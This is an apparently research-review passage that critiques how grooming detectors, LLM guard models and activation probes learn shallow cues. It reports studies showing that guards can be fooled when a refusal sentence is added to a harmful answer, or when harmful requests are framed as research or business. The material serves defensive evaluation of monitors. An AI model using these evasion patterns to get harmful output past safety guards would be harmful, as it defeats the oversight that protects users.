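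Their system runs after every new message. A BERT classifier reads a window of the latest 50 messages, or fewer near the beginning of the chat, and labels it suspicious or not. An aggregation rule then raises an alarm if five of the last ten windows are labeled suspicious.

The rule is meant to stop a single suspicious window from triggering an alarm. It gives less protection than ten independent classifications would, because the windows overlap. Once the chat is long enough, ten successive windows share 41 of their 50 messages, so one striking message can make all ten suspicious. Vogt and colleagues also tried other thresholds and found that requiring more suspicious windows raised precision but lowered recall and delayed the alarms.

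To score accuracy and earliness together, they used a latency-weighted F1. An alarm after l messages receives the penalty

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−p × (l − 1)))

The penalty is 0 for an alarm after the first message and approaches 1 as l grows. The constant p sets how quickly it rises. Vogt and colleagues chose p ≈ 0.0123, which gives a penalty of 0.5 at message 90, because about 20 grooming messages had typically occurred by then in the chats with labelled messages. The rest is simple:

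speed = 1 − median penalty over the grooming chats that the system flagged

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

The best version used BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models. It had a precision of 82%, a recall of 96% and an F1 of 0.89. It raised the alarm after a median of 18 messages, and its latency-weighted F1 was 0.81. Vogt and colleagues had no complete harmless chats, so they measured F1 on segments and measured the delay separately, on complete grooming chats only.

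An alarm after 18 messages is early, since the labelled chats typically took 90 messages to reach 20 grooming messages. The classifier may have detected faint early signs of grooming, or it may have recognised the opening of a decoy chat. Results on PANC can't show which explanation is right, because the dataset contains no harmless chats from the same chat rooms.

After each message, the system either raises an alarm or continues monitoring, and it classifies a chat as harmless only when the chat has ended. Vogt and colleagues rejected methods that stop monitoring once a chat looks safe, because an offender could get past them with a long harmless opening. The disadvantage of monitoring to the end is that every further message can trigger a false alarm.

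Vogt and colleagues did not consider the system ready for use and acknowledged weaknesses in its data. Earlier research had found that decoy chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion seen in some real cases. The chats are also old and contain no emojis. The classifier learned from segments, which often begin with a greeting, but had to judge windows that start in the middle of a conversation. The harmless chats contain hardly any close relationships, because Omegle's users were strangers. As an example of a feature that is "discriminative in our datasets but not in ...", Vogt and colleagues show two affectionate excerpts from grooming chats that triggered alarms but could equally have come from a couple.

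### Labels for single turns

An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the review, blame part of the problem on labels that cover a whole chat (*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*). If every segment of a grooming chat is labelled "grooming", a classifier learns to treat even small talk from that chat as a sign of harm.

An and colleagues used chats from ChatCoder2, in which annotators had sorted each turn into one of four groups: exchanging personal information, grooming, approaching the victim, or none of these. They counted grooming and approach turns as risky and all other turns as not risky, including every turn of a harmless chat. They had only 77 grooming chats for training and 69 for testing.

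They first trained RoBERTa to judge whether the current turn was risky, given up to 50 earlier turns. Then they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model through rewards and penalties, to teach its final layers when to raise the alarm. An alarm on a risky turn earned a reward, which was larger the earlier the alarm came, and an alarm on any other turn brought a penalty of the same size. If the model stayed silent to the end, it gained 1 point in a harmless chat and lost 1 point in a grooming chat.

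For comparison, An and colleagues retrained Vogt and colleagues' system and tested it on the same 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless segments. The BERT-base version flagged all the grooming chats, but its precision was 22%, compared with 82% in the original study. Precision fell because grooming made up only 0.6% of the new test, compared with 11% of the original. Both sets of results imply that the classifier flagged between 2% and 3% of the harmless segments, but in the new test these false alarms outnumbered the correct ones.

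An and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, which counts an alarm as correct only if it falls on a risky turn. By this measure, the older system had an F1 of 0.09 and the new one 0.64. The published precision figures imply that about 15 of the older system's 69 alarms in grooming chats fell on risky turns, compared with 59 of 69 for the new system. Nearly half of the older system's alarms fell on turns outside the three named groups, and 29% came during the exchange of personal information.

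This is some evidence that the older system recognised decoy chats by their openings. It isn't conclusive, because a classifier that reads 50 messages can raise an alarm on an innocent turn in response to a risky one just before it. Reinforcement learning moved many more alarms onto risky turns, but An and colleagues found that it lowered the model's F1 on whole chats from 0.78 to 0.71.

The paper concludes that the new system does more than react to sexual terms. Its direct evidence is a single cybersex chat between consenting adults, which the older system flagged and the new one did not.

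### Chat length as a cue

The grooming chats in this test average 2,050 turns and the harmless ones 36. Suppose a system ignores the text and raises an alarm at random on 0.1% of turns. Its chance of raising at least one alarm is

in a grooming chat of average length: 1 − 0.999^2050 ≈ 87%

in a harmless chat of average length: 1 − 0.999^36 ≈ 3.5%

This system is about 25 times as likely to raise an alarm in the long chat as in the short one, though the alarm contains no information about what anyone wrote. That ratio is higher than the 20 given to pressing for secrecy in the earlier worked example. The average length exaggerates the effect because a few grooming chats are extremely long. The median grooming chat in PANC as a whole has 1,055 messages, which gives a 65% chance of an alarm.

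Requiring alarms to fall on a risky turn removes much of this advantage, because a random alarm does so only as often as risky turns occur. If a fifth of the turns in a grooming chat were risky, the random system would get credit for about 17% of the long chats instead of 87%.

But the rule does nothing about the harmless chats, which are too short to give a system many chances to raise a false alarm. The results of An and colleagues imply that their final system raised about 56 false alarms on the 11,733 harmless segments, or 0.5%. If false alarms continued at the same rate per turn, a harmless chat of 2,050 turns would have a 24% chance of triggering one with this system and about a 71% chance with the older BERT-base system. These figures are rough because false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of chat. The risk might be lower for most long friendships and higher for couples.

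A system could also exploit the difference in length by waiting. PANC has no harmless segment of more than 150 messages, so a system that raised an alarm only at message 151 would never raise a false one, and it would catch every grooming chat that lasted that long. The penalty for late alarms discourages this but doesn't rule out milder forms of waiting. There is no clear sign that An and colleagues' system exploited length in this way. Reinforcement learning made its alarms somewhat later, but false alarms on harmless chats rose from about 40 to 56. Tests on complete harmless chats would show whether it did. Until such chats are available, developers could at least report false alarms per thousand messages, which would make results on short and long chats easier to compare.

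### How decoy chats differ from chats with children

Even if the harmless chats were the right length, a detector would still learn grooming from conversations with adults posing as minors. In *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021) checked how much this matters by comparing 60 transcripts of chats with convicted offenders: 20 with real victims under 18, 20 with Perverted Justice volunteers and 20 with police officers who posed as minors. US police agencies supplied the chats with victims and officers.

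Two annotators agreed on more than 80% of labels in a sample of six chats, and one of them, an expert on child exploitation, then labelled most of the rest. They marked O'Connell's stages of grooming, along with 14 tactics. Most chats in all three groups contained every stage, so Ringenberg and colleagues did not test for differences there. Six tactics differed significantly. The table gives the share of chats in which each one occurred:

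| Tactic | Volunteer decoys | Real victims | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing sexual history | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Asking what the other person would be willing to do | 85% | 55% | 25% |
| Discussing phone calls | 75% | 55% | 25% |
| Acknowledging the age difference | 95% | 35% | 90% |
| Paying personal compliments | 100% | 65% | 83% |
| Handing control to the other person | 100% | 75% | 70% |

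Length complicates this comparison too. The volunteers' chats averaged 1,425 lines, the victims' 523 and the police chats 257, and a tactic has more chances to occur in a longer chat. But length can't explain why sexual history and the age difference came up more often with police officers than with victims, since the police chats were the shortest. Ringenberg and colleagues suggest that many victims already knew the offender, so neither needed to raise these subjects. The result for handing over control (p = 0.03) is the least secure, because one result of that strength could easily arise by chance among 14 comparisons.

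The other eight tactics, including coercion, sexual violence and discussion of images, showed no significant difference. This does not fit well with the earlier research that found no extortion in decoy chats. However, with 20 chats in each group, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference.

The annotators also noticed that decoys wrote differently from real victims. The decoys, who were volunteers and police officers, needed evidence for a conviction, so they repeatedly asked offenders to explain euphemisms or to state what would happen at a meeting. Real victims rarely did this. Decoys also made excuses to avoid video calls and meetings, which victims seldom did, and victims tended to refuse unwelcome sexual talk more firmly. A detector trained on decoy chats can learn to treat the decoys' habits as signs of grooming, but these habits will be largely missing when the other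 person is a real child.

Decoys' questions also draw out explicit statements that an offender might not make to a child. Ringenberg and colleagues therefore expect a search for sexual language to work better on decoy chats than on chats with real victims. They did not test a detector, so they could not measure the difference. Sexual talk was common in the victims' chats too, but half of those chats contained no discussion of sexual history. A detector that relied heavily on that subject would have less evidence in them.

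Some offenders hardly appear in the decoy chats. Lykousas and Patsakis note that volunteers could not agree to requests for pictures or webcam sessions, and that offenders who want these quickly move on to another target when they don't get them. The Perverted Justice chats used to train a detector therefore include many offenders who were patient enough to keep talking and few who wanted only images.

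## How detectors do on conversations from other sources

A transfer test runs a detector on conversations from a source it wasn't trained on. If the detector has learned to recognise Perverted Justice chats instead of grooming, its performance should fall. A large fall suggests that some of what it learned holds only for the first source, but so much changes between sources that the fall can't show which cue mattered. The new conversations may also be harder to judge.

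A transfer test also shows little about how well a detector resists evasion, because nobody in the test is trying to get past it. For example, a detector may fail on a new platform because teenagers there use different slang, and an offender would have no obvious way to exploit that failure.

Good results on another source can also mislead, because a shallow cue will work on both sources if their harmful conversations differ from the harmless ones in the same superficial way.

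### A second grooming collection

*Enhanced Online Grooming Detection Employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis* (Street, Ihianle and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector designed to identify whether an adult is talking to a child. A classifier gives each message a score from 0 (child) to 1 (adult), and the system discards scores close to 0.5. It then runs a significance test on the remaining scores to classify each participant as an adult, a child or unclear. The system labels a conversation as grooming if it finds one adult and one child.

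They trained classifiers on Perverted Justice chats and tested them on a held-back fifth of those chats, then on PAN-2012. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that here used word counts:

| Classifier | Messages correct, Perverted Justice | Messages correct, PAN-2012 | Conversation F1, Perverted Justice | Conversation F1, PAN-2012 |
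|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88.8% | 67.2% | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| BERT | 87.3% | 66.4% | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| SVM | 76.0% | 63.4% | 0.871 | 0.748 |

Street and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa's small drop in performance on whole conversations was unlikely to matter in practice. However, they report that they trained the detector for this test on the full Perverted Justice archive, and that PAN-2012 includes 80% of an earlier version of that archive. The detector had therefore probably seen many of the test chats during training.

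The two F1 columns aren't comparable either. The Perverted Justice test contained no harmless chats, so false alarms were impossible and F1 depended only on recall. RoBERTa's recall was about 95% on Perverted Justice and 94% on PAN-2012, while the SVM's fell from 77% to 61%. Some of that fall may be because PAN-2012 cuts chats into segments, which leaves fewer messages for the significance test.

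Wrong labels may explain the poor results on single messages, which look like a failure to transfer. In the PAN-2012 grooming chats, 68% of messages carried the offender's label, a share that Street and colleagues found implausible. A classifier that labeled every message as an adult's would have been right about as often as RoBERTa. Yet RoBERTa identified one adult and one child in 94% of the grooming conversations, which would be surprising if it misclassified most of the messages from the supposed children.

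The study therefore can't show how well the detector would do on new chats. Street and colleagues expect current grooming conversations to differ from both collections more than the collections differ from each other.

### Training on other kinds of manipulation

Grooming chats are scarce, so Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach (2026) asked in *Luring as a Proxy* whether a grooming detector could learn from other manipulative text. They fine-tuned twelve BERT models, each on a different collection of text, such as threats, phishing emails, flirting, or messages from a game in which players deceive one another. For harmless examples, they used two collections of everyday dialogues, DailyDialog and Conversation Chronicles. The training data contained no grooming chats.

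The test set contained the 500 longest of 585 Perverted Justice chats and the 500 longest everyday dialogues. Fan and colleagues split each conversation into overlapping windows of 128 tokens and used at most the first 25, which cover about 900 tokens. They compared several rules for combining the window results, including majority voting, which flagged a conversation if most windows looked manipulative, and max pooling, which used only the highest-scoring window. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

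| Training text | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, highest-scoring window |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Deception in a game | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Persuasion for a good cause | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Mental manipulation | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Flirty messages | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Social engineering | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Everyday persuasion | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The model trained on flirty messages did no better than chance, although those messages were the closest in meaning to the grooming chats. The threats were much further away in meaning but the closest in toxicity. Fan and colleagues concluded that toxic language and style help a model transfer more than similar subject matter does. On this view, the successful models learned features that grooming shares with threats and deception.

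The other possibility is that almost any difference in style separates these grooming chats from these everyday dialogues. The accuracy of 0.02 supports this. When each conversation was classified by its highest-scoring window, the model trained on everyday persuasion flagged nearly every harmless dialogue as manipulative and missed nearly every grooming chat. It separated the two groups almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Fan and colleagues noted this inversion and left it for later work. Both models that inverted the labels were trained on synthetic text, so they may have learned to associate polished writing with manipulation and careless typing with ordinary talk.

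The paper's appendix has stronger evidence. Fan and colleagues took internal representations of the first 128 tokens of each conversation from a BERT model they had not fine-tuned, then checked whether conversations with similar representations had the same label. This nearest-neighbour method was right 99.7% of the time. It used labels from the test set, so nobody could deploy it as a detector, but it shows that the two groups look very different even in their opening lines, which are unlikely to contain much grooming.

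The harmless half of the test also came from the same two collections as the harmless training examples, so a model could do well by flagging anything that didn't resemble those examples. The model trained on threats learned from only 320 texts, yet it was more accurate on the grooming test (0.99) than on held-out text from its own collection (0.91). The 25 windows gave it more chances to find something in each grooming chat, but the result also suggests that the grooming test was easy.

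Some models still failed, so not every difference in style was enough at the threshold Fan and colleagues used. A shared manipulative style may have contributed to the successes, but the test can't establish this, and there is better evidence that the test set was easy to separate. Harmless chats between flirting adults on the same kind of platform would be a much more informative comparison.

### Grading risk in chats with victims, police and decoys

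Decoy chats differ from chats with real victims in tactics and style, so a detector trained on decoy chats might miss real grooming. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) compared classifiers on offenders' chats with victims, police officers and decoys.

Annotators checked passages of four messages for twelve grooming strategies, such as secrecy, coercion and requests for images. Each strategy scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The total determined whether a passage counted as moderate, significant or severe risk. The exact boundaries are unclear, because a passage had to exceed 0.5 to qualify for a level, but the published formulas peak at about 0.40 for significant risk and 0.16 for severe risk.

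Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned three encoder classifiers separately for each group. The table gives the range of their F1 scores, with the share of words missing from the models' vocabulary in the last row:

| | Victims | Police | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 0.89–0.90 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Significant risk | 0.39–0.43 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Severe risk | 0.68–0.74 | 0.53–0.82 | 0.67–0.71 |
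| Overall | 0.67–0.68 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Unfamiliar words | 20.7% | 26.7% | 30.8% |

They attributed the errors to indirect and coded language, including misspellings, abbreviations and emojis unfamiliar to the models. The decoy chats fit this explanation, since they had the most unfamiliar words and the lowest overall scores. The other two groups don't fit it, because the classifiers did slightly better on police chats than on victims' chats, even though the police chats had more unfamiliar words. Even a consistent correlation across three groups would be weak evidence, because the groups differ in many other ways. Unfamiliar words also aren't necessarily coded, since ordinary teenage chat is full of misspellings and abbreviations.

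Every classifier did better on severe than on significant risk, in all three groups. If coded language in the most serious passages were the main problem, severe risk should have had the lowest scores. A simpler explanation for the lower scores on significant risk is that it is the middle level, so a classifier can confuse it with the level above or below.

A companion study more directly supports the idea that the models depend on explicit words. Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, trained a model to predict the total strategy score for passages of three messages. The mean squared error was between 6.6 and 9.1 for severe passages, a typical miss of about three strategies, and between 1.2 and 1.9 for the other two levels. They read the severe passages that the model had misjudged and found many without sexually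 explicit language, but they did not report how often correctly judged passages also lacked it. Models trained to minimise squared error also tend to predict values near the average, which produces large errors on unusually high scores whatever the wording.

Both studies trained and tested each model within one group, so neither measured transfer. To learn whether decoy chats are an adequate substitute, researchers would have to train on them and test on chats with victims. The studies also included no harmless conversations. A classifier that rates a severe passage as moderate underestimates the danger, but it might still flag the conversation.

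### Guard models on new prompts

Developers can also train guard models on the same public collections that researchers use to test them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

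These figures mix harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that lets nearly everything through therefore gets many public prompts right and few new ones, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Young's overall results for harmful and harmless prompts allow an estimate of the share of harmful prompts that each model caught, but only as a range, because the models' results on the ten harmless new prompts are unknown.

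| Guard model | Accuracy on all prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% → 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |

The different mix can explain all of Llama Guard's apparent decline but almost none of Qwen3Guard's. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singled out as the model that generalised best, performed steadily across the two sets, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless ones.

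Qwen3Guard's fall may be due to contamination, meaning that its training data included the public test prompts or close copies of them. This is plausible because a large share of those prompts were jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023, but Young acknowledged that the results can't prove it.

The new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones, as many presented a request as research or company business and avoided openly harmful words. Young wrote them for the study and acknowledged a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. They may have been harder, in which case Qwen3Guard would have done badly on them even if its training data had not included the public prompts.

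Some of the labels are debatable too. In one example labelled as an attack, the user asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. In another, the user asks for an exception to a shop's returns policy after a death in the family. A guard model may be right to allow these requests. The annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied the same standard, not that the standard was correct.

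New prompts written in the same style as the public ones would help to separate these explanations. If contamination were the cause, the models should do worse on the new prompts even though they were no harder. Young tested Qwen3Guard with seven instruction templates, and its accuracy on the full set varied by only one percentage point. Young took this as a sign that the model understood harm, but every template used the same prompts, so the accuracy of a model that had memorised the public ones could have varied just as little.

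### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided some of these problems by testing on datasets left out of training. He assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary questions and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads. After merging two similar datasets, he left out each dataset in turn, trained an activation probe on the rest and tested it on the one left out.

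He measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on the share of malicious prompts or the choice of threshold, so it avoids the main difficulty with Young's comparison. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset not used in training. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

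Results vary widely by dataset and model, which the averages don't show. The Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. A probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in an unseen dataset of prompt injections, but one on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. It is therefore hard to predict from a benchmark score how a probe will do on a new source.

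Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Single-class datasets were only part of the problem, since Fomin also found a 12.5-point accuracy gap on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

To look for the cues, Fomin broke the activations into more interpretable features and checked how much weight each one kept when a dataset was left out of training. In the Llama probe, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when he left out one of the datasets. This suggests that the probe uses shortcuts, but removing all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points because other features carried similar information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause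 the gap.

He also removed the parts of the activations that best predicted the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one unfamiliar dataset and fell by 34 on another. Overall, it fell by 1.75 points. Information about the source apparently overlaps with information about harm, so it is hard to remove one without the other. None of the seven remedies he tried closed the gap.

Other transfer tests have found much larger drops. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reported that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets, and concluded that the probes had learned superficial patterns. Fomin's probes may have lost less because they were trained on a wider variety of sources.

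A near-total failure can also mean that the detector wasn't built for the task being tested. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI's detector is designed to detect prompt injections, while JailbreakBench's harmful examples are mostly direct requests for harmful content. Fomin found that the same detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests in his tests. It also caught only 8% of the injections hidden in other material, so the mismatch doesn't explain all of its failures.

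### New scenarios and real conversations

Most of these guard model tests used single prompts. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested longer interactions with TrajSafe, a monitor that follows an exchange and gives the chatbot feedback when it detects a risk. The test tasks came from AgentHarm, a collection of malicious requests to AI agents, and covered kinds of threat that were absent from TrajSafe's training. A different language model turned the tasks into multi-step plans, so TrajSafe couldn't rely on patterns specific to the model that had produced its training data.

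The paper concludes that TrajSafe generalises to the new tasks. Testing on new tasks is more demanding than testing on held-out conversations from the same scenarios. However, the test measured how much harm the chatbot did, and all the tasks were openly malicious, so a monitor that intervened often would do well even if it could not tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. In the main experiments, TrajSafe intervened on about 40% of turns.

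*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested how well a monitor trained on synthetic conversations works on real ones. The monitor, CompanionGuard, looks for harmful replies by AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. To create the training conversations, one language model played a user and another played the companion for up to seven turns. A third model identified the first harmful reply. The conversation up to and including that reply became a harmful example, and the same conversation without the last exchange became a safe one. The two examples share a topic, characters and most of their wording, so these features can't easily reveal the label.

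On held-out synthetic conversations, CompanionGuard had an F1 of 0.77. Flagging everything would have scored 0.76, because 62% of the test examples were harmful. CompanionGuard's accuracy of 74%, compared with 62% for flagging everything, is better evidence that it had learned something. On one collection of real conversations, its F1 was 0.59. The drop from 0.77 is hard to interpret because F1 depends on what share of the conversations are harmful. A better comparison is with Llama Guard 3, the model CompanionGuard started from, which scored 0.30 on the same real conversations even with the new list of harms in its instructions. Some of what CompanionGuard learned from synthetic conversations therefore seems to have carried over, though part of the gain could come from flagging more conversations of every kind.

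The real conversations came from *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), a collection of 2,123 exchanges with the companion app Replika that users had posted on Reddit. People probably post unusual or upsetting exchanges more often than dull ones, so even this collection may not resemble a platform's ordinary traffic. Ren and colleagues tested general language models as judges on these conversations. The stronger models had high overall accuracy but still struggled to recognise manipulation and flagged some harmless conversations.

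## What happens when one feature is changed and the harm is not

A controlled edit changes only one feature of a harmful text and leaves the harm in place, whereas a transfer test changes many features at once. If the monitor's verdict changes after a controlled edit, the edit caused it. Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the form of a harmful text and removing the harm. A monitor that still flags the result is responding to the form.

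Both kinds of test need a control. Adding a sentence makes a text longer and dilutes whatever the monitor was responding to, so some verdicts close to the threshold will flip regardless of the sentence's content. Researchers therefore also make neutral edits of the same kind, and treat only the difference between the two results as evidence about the cue. They can easily check that an edit did what they intended when it only adds a sentence, but this is harder when a language model rewrites the text.

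### Refusals attached to harmful answers

To train guard models that check a chatbot's answers, developers often get the harmless examples from a model with safety training, which refuses harmful requests, and the harmful ones from a model without it, which complies. Refusals then appear almost exclusively among the harmless answers. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two widely used training sets, counting only answers to harmful prompts:

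| Answer and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

In GR-Train, 87% of the harmless answers are refusals, compared with 0.55% of the harmful ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that an answer is harmless by about 158. In WildGuardMix, every refusal is harmless. Training on either set rewards a guard model for treating refusal language as proof of safety, although an answer can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions.

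Feng and colleagues tested whether nine guard models do this, using 282 harmful answers from WildGuardTest and 394 from Aegis2 Test. They added a short refusal at the start, middle or end of each answer and left the prompt and the original answer unchanged. They used three refusal sentences, based on the most frequent refusals in WildGuardMix. As controls, they used three sentences that were not refusals. One introduced the answer, one remarked that the topic involved safety, and one stated an unrelated fact.

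They measured the effect with a detection failure rate:

detection failure rate = harmful answers that the guard flags before the edit but passes after at least one of the three added sentences ÷ all harmful answers

The denominator includes harmful answers that the guard missed even without the added sentence, so the rate can't exceed the guard's recall. The table gives the results on WildGuardTest with the sentence added at the start. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

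| Guard model | Training data | Recall before edits | Failure rate, refusals | Failure rate, neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
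| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful answers it had previously caught, and one of the three refusals was enough to produce all of these failures. For other models, the controls change the interpretation. Qwen3Guard 8B's failure rate was 6.0% with refusals and 3.9% with neutral sentences alone, a difference of about six answers out of 282, so the 6.0% figure overstates any refusal shortcut.

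Feng and colleagues broke the refusals into parts and tested each part on WildGuard. A fragment that mentioned the request without refusing it flipped no verdicts. A partial refusal flipped 4.6%, the complete sentence 21.4%, and the complete sentence with an apology 37.7%. WildGuard therefore responds to something close to the meaning of a refusal, not simply to a keyword. This is still a shallow cue, because a refusal can be added or removed without changing the harm.

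Five of the guards also give a separate verdict on whether the answer is a refusal. When an added sentence flipped the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict from compliance to refusal in 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. A guard can therefore treat refusal language as a sign of safety without classifying the whole answer as a refusal.

The effect appeared wherever the refusal was placed. WildGuard's failure rate on WildGuardTest was 18.9% with the refusal in the middle and 19.6% with it at the end. On Aegis2 Test, the rate was above 54% in all three positions and reached 59.4% at the end. Llama Guard 3 1B also failed most often with the refusal at the end, at 39.1% on Aegis2 Test. Feng and colleagues report results for the neutral sentences only at the start of answers in WildGuardTest, so these figures have no matching baseline. However, WildGuard's baseline at the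 start was so low that the refusals probably explain most of its failures elsewhere too.

Smaller models generally did worse. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller model's failure rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average across both test sets and all three positions. This matters because services that screen every conversation have a strong reason to choose a small, cheap model.

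### Varied training data and masked components

The two guards trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it stayed close to their control rates. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, some of which explain the danger, offer other help or move the conversation to a safer topic. A guard trained on these can learn that a harmless answer doesn't have to be a refusal.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training. A better test would train the same model with and without the added answers. The added answers are all harmless, so they can't teach a guard that refusals sometimes accompany harm. Harmful answers that contain refusals would teach this directly.

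Feng and colleagues tried repairing the guard without retraining its weights, by finding the parts of the network that produce the mistake and switching them off. They collected up to 300 cases in which a refusal at the start had flipped a guard's verdict, along with 150 ordinary answers, half of them refusals. They attached an on/off switch to every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and to every neuron in the layers between these heads.

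An optimisation procedure divided these components into two groups. With only the first group switched on, the guard had to give its correct verdicts. With only the second group on, it had to reproduce the mistaken ones. The procedure minimised

10 × error of the first group + 1 × error of the second group + 10 × size of the second group

The last term keeps the second group small. Once the procedure finished, they permanently set that group's contribution to zero, which adds no computation when the guard runs. The group made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

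The repair lowered the mean failure rate of the seven guards not trained on Aegis2 data. With refusals at the start, the mean rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The mean rate also fell at positions not used in the repair, from 7.7% to 2.3% in the middle and from 12.2% to 2.8% at the end. On BeaverTails, a test set not used in the repair, the mean rate at the start fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. The guards could still recognise genuine refusals. GuardReasoner 1B improved least and still had a failure rate of 11.7%.

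The repaired guards may have improved partly because they flagged more answers of every kind. Mean recall on WildGuardTest rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, while mean F1 fell slightly, so precision must have fallen in at least some guards. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the published figures imply a drop in precision from about 70% to 56%. WildGuard's precision fell much less, from about 87% to 81%, so flagging more answers overall is unlikely to explain its improvement.

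A guard can also have a low failure rate when it misses most harmful conversations. When Feng and colleagues switched off only neurons in WildGuard, the failure rate at the start fell to zero, but recall fell to 30%, so few correct verdicts remained that could change. They also tested the repaired guards with the same three refusals they had used to find the faulty components, so the results show that the repair works for new positions and datasets, but not whether it works for new wordings.

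### Activation probes and the form of a request

An activation probe reads a model's internal states, so it might seem able to detect a request's meaning regardless of its wording. *False Sense of Security*, which reported the large drops on unfamiliar datasets described earlier, also tested this in three studies. The researchers trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, using the activations at the last token of each request in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

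The first experiment compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on familiar data. The naive Bayes classifier's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% in most tests. This shows that wording was enough to separate the two groups, but not that the probes relied on it.

In the second study, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms in harmful requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The rewritten requests were all harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them.

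The third study looked for the features responsible by having GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests, which changed their sentence structure but not their harmless meaning. The probes then labelled 83% to 100% of the paraphrases correctly. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the characteristic phrasing and structure of the harmful requests. The probes also frequently raised false alarms on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, from which the researchers identified a second pattern, trigger words.

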